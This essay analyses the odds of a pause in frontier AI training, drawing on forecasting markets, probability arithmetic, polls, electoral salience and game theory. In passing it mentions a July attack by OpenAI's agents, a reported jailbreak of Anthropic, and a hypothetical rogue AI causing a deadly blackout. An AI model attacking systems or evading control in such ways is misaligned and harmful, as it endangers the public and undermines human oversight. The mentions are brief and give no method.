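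The same question, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all*, had stood at 5 per cent in October 2024, with 82 forecasters. The fall to 2.5 per cent by mid-2025 doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters had become more sceptical, because less time remained. The earlier figure works out at about 0.3 per cent a month over almost 15 months, and the later one at about 0.4 per cent a month over six months. A probability for a short period will usually be low, and people often quote it as if it covered all time.

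Traders on Manifold bet on the same question and disagreed with Metaculus. In Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, a market with fewer than 60 traders, the price was 4 per cent in February 2025 and 12 per cent in May. With no pause in sight, a jump of that size is better evidence about the market than about the laboratories.

OpenAI stopped some of its training in August and September 2026. This doesn't prove the forecasters wrong, because the question covered only announcements before 2026. Even without that deadline, the August pause would not have counted, because it applied to one kind of training on the latest models. The September pause came closer to qualifying. It lasted 11 days, which would have been enough because the question set no minimum length, but OpenAI chose which models to stop by their capability, while the question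 required a halt to all runs above a certain size. Anthropic's November announcement wouldn't clearly have counted either, since *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes a late start for one model.

The pauses do show that the chance of such an event can change quickly, so a forecast made in a quiet period is a poor guide to what people will do after a scare. In *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked whether the same three laboratories would pause a model before 2025 because they detected dangerous capabilities, and the answer was no for all three. Anyone who had extended that record into 2026 would have expected no pauses, yet OpenAI paused twice within about ten weeks of the July attack.

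One outcome can't show whether 2.5 per cent was the right probability. If forecasters gave 2.5 per cent to each of 200 separate events, about five should happen. A critic would need a record like that to say the forecasters were too sceptical.

The wording of a question can matter more than the forecasters' mood. Kalshi's contract terms count a pause by any of four companies in developing or training any model, or in any other AI research. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* showed this market at 13 per cent in early June 2026, for a pause before 2027. On a plain reading, OpenAI's August pause met those terms, although it would have failed the stricter Metaculus test. By 10 October, Polymarket traders gave a 40 per cent chance that Anthropic would pause AI training within the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on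 Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). On 26 October, Anthropic's prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month, so a trader would have needed to know whether a late start counted as a pause.

### Ten countries at 20 per cent each

Some people calculate a probability near zero themselves instead of using forecasters' estimates. In an online discussion in 2023, a sceptic listed ten parties that could compete in AI even under sanctions: the European Union, Britain, China, Russia, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the United States, Canada, Japan and Taiwan. The sceptic gave each a 20 per cent chance of deciding to pause and multiplied these to get 0.2^10, or about one in ten million.

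That multiplication is correct only if the ten decisions are independent, meaning that nine governments choosing to pause would not change the probability that the tenth would. Another participant objected that the governments would be responding to the same facts. If AI proved hard to control, they would all have reason to worry at once.

We can infer very little about the chance that all parties pause from their individual chances alone. If each of ten parties has a 20 per cent chance of pausing, the chance that all ten pause can be anywhere from zero, if they never all pause in the same circumstances, to 20 per cent, if they always make the same decision.

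Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a shared shock, such as a deadly accident, which raises every party's chance of pausing to 80 per cent. To keep each party's overall chance at 20 per cent, its chance without the shock must be about 13 per cent, since 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.133 = 0.2. The chance that all ten pause is then

0.1 × 0.8^10 + 0.9 × 0.133^10 ≈ 0.011,

or about 1 per cent. That is roughly 100,000 times the sceptic's figure, although no party has become more willing on average.

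| Parties that must agree | Independent decisions | With the shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00001% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 3% |
| 2 | 4% | 8% |

All these inputs, including the 20 per cent, are illustrative, and nobody has measured the chance of a shock or its effect. The table shows how much the answer depends on whether the decisions are linked and how many of them are necessary, two assumptions the sceptic doesn't examine when multiplying the probabilities.

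The sceptic agreed that the decisions weren't fully independent but denied that this made a pause likely. Workers who fear for their jobs might be a majority in one country and not in another, and the rulers of some countries don't need to listen to them. The sceptic also argued that each country that pauses could make the rest less likely to join, because the reward for defecting grows as more countries pause. If so, the chance that all of them pause could be lower than if their decisions were independent.

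This is a fair objection to the 80 per cent in the example, but it applies mainly to countries that could win a race by themselves. The sceptic granted that a country far behind has no reason to race and would do better to license the technology later, and most of the ten are far behind. Canada and Saudi Arabia could not keep building frontier models without chips that others design and make, so the United States and China could bring them into an agreement or leave them out. An agreement probably needs closer to two countries than ten, though perhaps also Taiwan and the Netherlands, which host TSMC and ASML.

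With two parties, a reader can avoid assuming independence by multiplying the chance that the United States sincerely offers a verified pause by the chance that China accepts if it does. If the offer has a 20 per cent chance and acceptance 50 per cent, the result is 10 per cent. If China would treat the offer as an opening to overtake, and acceptance has only a 5 per cent chance, the result is 1 per cent. It is therefore most useful to debate how China would react to a real offer. Its reaction to Amodei's essay in September is weak evidence of this, since he had no power to offer anything on behalf of the United States.

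Multiplying also covers only one route to a pause. If a treaty, matching national laws and an emergency order each had a 3 per cent chance, and no two could happen together, the chance of a pause by one of these routes would be 9 per cent.

### The chance of a pause, the chance of success and the effect of a campaign

Even an accurate low probability may answer the wrong question. People who argue about the odds can have three quantities in mind:

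- **The chance of a pause** is how likely it is that one happens at all.
- **The chance of success** is the conditional probability that a pause happens if governments seriously try for one.
- **The effect of a campaign** is how much a given effort changes either of these.

Forecasting sites estimate the chance that a pause will happen. Someone who asks whether a pause is feasible, in the philosophers' sense, wants to know how likely an attempt would be to succeed. A donor or campaigner needs to know what effect a campaign would have, and none of the forecasts above measures that.

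Suppose a donor values a pause at $100 billion. Forecasters put the chance of a pause at 2 per cent, and a campaign for one would cost $100 million.

| What the campaign does | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the chance of a pause from 2% to 2.5% | $500 million | $400 million |
| Raises it from 2% to 2.05% | $50 million | −$50 million |
| Raises it from 2% to 2.5%, but adds one percentage point to the chance of a weak pause that does $60 billion of harm | −$100 million | −$200 million |

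The chance of a pause starts at 2 per cent in every row, so the donor can't use that figure to decide whether to fund the campaign. The decision depends on how much the campaign changes that chance, any harm it does by accident, and what else the money could buy. If the same $100 million could buy $700 million worth of safety research, the donor should prefer the research even to the campaign in the top row.

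A low chance of a pause does count against working for one when the chance is low because governments would probably fail even if they tried. A campaign that made governments ten percentage points more likely to try would add six points to the chance of a pause if attempts succeeded 60 per cent of the time, but only a tenth of a point if they succeeded 1 per cent of the time. The chance may also be very low because there are several separate obstacles, and a campaign that removes one of them achieves little until somebody removes the rest.

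PauseAI says that decision theory recommends trying for a pause even if you consider one quite improbable. It makes exceptions for people who doubt the largest risks or have better strategies, but it leaves out the chance that a campaign does harm. If the probability of a pause is as low as one in a million, nobody can tell whether an effort doubles it or halves it, so a large imagined benefit is no longer a reason to act.

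A senator who spends a year pushing for a pause has less time and fewer favours left for a register of chips or an inspection agency. Those measures are more likely to pass than a pause, and they would make a later pause more likely to succeed. But campaigning for a pause can sometimes help them too. PauseAI expects its demands to make milder proposals look reasonable, which could lead to a chip register even if a pause never happens.

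**A weak pause.** The sceptic who feared secret government programmes also worried that a badly enforced pause would make a strong one harder to get later. Another commenter said this could happen if China caught up while the United States paused alone, or if powerful industries pointed out that the pause had done little to reduce any immediate danger. That commenter thought an early pause was about equally likely to raise or lower the chance of a later one. Others expect it to help, because governments would have built the necessary institutions and people would have seen that a pause works. The measures against COVID-19 show that experience can both help and hurt. Scientists learned a great deal, but in many countries part of the public became less willing to accept such measures again. A halt to frontier training would disturb daily life far less than a lockdown, so a similar backlash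 is less likely.

### What the polls measure

Supporters of a pause often answer low probabilities with polls. PauseAI says that almost 70 per cent of people support a pause on AI development and that more than 60 per cent support a treaty against artificial general intelligence. Polls in the autumn of 2026 found wide concern, though most asked about something milder than a pause:

- In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent that the speed was about right and 8 per cent that it was too slow. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, add that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.
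- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.
- The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, in which 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 33 per cent saw a high risk that it would lead to human extinction.

Someone who says that AI is developing too fast may want new safety tests, slower adoption of robots or a treaty, so these figures don't measure support for a global pause. The CBS result suggests that support falls when people are asked about stopping AI development rather than slowing it. Half of the people in the ABC poll also said AI was good for them personally.

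In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of Americans called competing with China highly important, far below the share who said the same of human control. A president who cites China as the reason for refusing a pause therefore relies on an argument that ranks low with the public.

### Whether voters care enough

Public opinion affects governments mainly when it changes how people vote. Political scientists call the weight that voters give an issue its salience. The sceptic in the feasibility debate, who cited Gallup's polls, thought that hostility to AI was widespread but shallow. On this view, politicians would respond with popular but minor laws, such as limits on data centres' water use, and voters would punish anyone who damaged the economy to stop AI.

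The 2026 midterm campaign weakens the claim that the issue does not affect elections. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech article that draws on The Washington Post, reports that AI and data centres became important topics in many races, including close ones for governor of Ohio and for Senate seats in Ohio and Michigan. Some Republican candidates distanced themselves from the Trump administration's support for data centres. In the ABC poll, 17 per cent called AI extremely bad for society and 2 per cent extremely good, so people with strong feelings about AI are overwhelmingly negative. A small group that votes on one issue can matter in a race decided by two percentage points.

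But most of that political energy went into concerns about electricity, jobs and construction near people's homes. In the same ABC poll, about twice as many people saw a high risk to jobs as saw a high risk of extinction. Forty per cent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24 per cent of Republicans. A politician can satisfy voters who dislike a local data centre by moving it to another state, without stopping frontier training. The sceptic's prediction of minor laws may still be right.

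The other writer in that debate doubted that voters would punish a pause, because people would keep using the AI systems they already had. This is plausible for the products voters use, but less so for their savings. The prospect of tighter regulation alone sent technology shares down sharply after the midterms, and an actual pause would probably cost shareholders more.

### How fast the odds could move

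Governments might decide on a pause during a crisis, whereas polls measure opinion in ordinary times. Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded Gladstone AI, a firm that assessed the risks of AI for the US government in 2024, and have interviewed arms control negotiators about a treaty with China. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris tells Shapira that a treaty is a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. But he expects a rogue AI to cause a deadly accident, after which Trump would deal directly with Xi. His example is a month-long power failure that affects 93 million people and kills two million.

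The two statements are consistent, because the second is about a conditional probability. Suppose such an accident has a 10 per cent chance of happening by some date, and a pause has a 40 per cent chance if the accident happens and a 1 per cent chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of a pause is then 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 4.9 per cent, and more than four-fifths of that comes from the case where the accident happens. Someone who looked only at present politics would estimate the chance at 1 per cent.

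One scenario from the 2023 workshop involves a milder shock. Terrorists use an AI system in 2026 to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal makes governments more willing to pause. The United States then leads an effort to ban training runs above 10^28 FLOP. China resists at first but complies because its access to chips depends on it. The participants wrote this to illustrate how a pause could happen, not to predict one.

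Real events partly support the idea that fear leads governments and companies to act. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic within days of the reported jailbreak, and at least one participant in the online discussion that summer raised their estimate of how quickly Washington could restrain AI. But the July attack by OpenAI's agents led to pauses of days or weeks inside one company, and no government restricted training in response. Smaller incidents may frighten people or get them used to such events.

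A shock would also help only if a workable plan existed. Harris says governments still lack the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped. One commenter expected a pause to need public support, detailed proposals and at least two rounds of negotiation, and then to start two years later. Another replied that the US government could order the largest American laboratories to stop immediately and settle the details later. Both may be right, since an emergency halt in one country takes much less preparation than a verified halt in two.

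Trump's language on AI changed during the autumn. He had called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to the ABC poll report. After the November summit, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*, first published in The Epoch Times. He ruled out regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A global pause would very likely destroy that much of AI companies' value, so his statement raises the odds of shared safety tests more than the odds of a pause.

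### Does pessimism make itself true?

PauseAI warns that being overconfident that we are powerless can only act as a self-fulfilling prophecy. One online writer similarly complains that a major obstacle to support for a pause is people's sense that it can't happen. These claims are true only if people prefer a pause, hold back because they expect others to, and would act differently if that expectation changed.

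Game theory shows when these conditions hold. In the stag hunt described earlier, each government expects to do better by pausing if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to pause. If both put that chance at 20 per cent, both race, and their beliefs seem justified because neither paused. If both put it at 50 per cent, both pause. Greater confidence that the other will pause doesn't change either government's choice in a deadlock, and in a prisoner's dilemma played once it only makes cheating more tempting.

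Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, summarises a mathematical paper on racing AI firms that reaches a similar result. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. When trust between the firms is low, every equilibrium in the model ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, stopping at once and racing to ruin are both equilibria, and which one occurs can depend on what the firms expect. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Pessimism about a pause can therefore help cause a race when trust is intermediate. When trust is low, optimism is not enough, and the firms would first need better grounds for trust, such as a way to detect quickly when one of them is still racing.

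Some of the public record fits the middle range. Anthropic has said that it expects to slow down if other developers verifiably do so, and in July campaigners planned a march to ask the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for public promises of that kind. Such promises are easy to make and would show whether the companies are waiting for each other. An organiser claimed that an earlier protest had helped to produce statements from the companies, but kept the evidence private, so outsiders can't check the claim. Bessent has said that America can't pause because China won't. If he meant it, that also has the form of a self-fulfilling belief.

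Supporters of a pause face the opposite charge, that they believe it is possible because they want it. Those who think pessimism is self-fulfilling also have a motive to overstate the odds. PauseAI's claim that a ban in California alone would halt cutting-edge development looks like an example, since Chinese laboratories are only months behind. But sceptics have motives too. Companies that want to keep developing AI benefit if the public thinks nobody can stop them. One commenter suspected that AI safety researchers had been slow to support a pause partly because many of them love the technology and dislike campaigning.

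Motives don't show who is right. A reader can test both sides by asking for a probability, a date, a definition of a pause, and an event that would change the speaker's mind. A campaigner who says "3 per cent by 2030, and we think we can make it 4" answers the charge of wishful thinking without giving up the campaign. A sceptic who says "near zero" should be able to say what the figure would become if the US formally offered China a pause.
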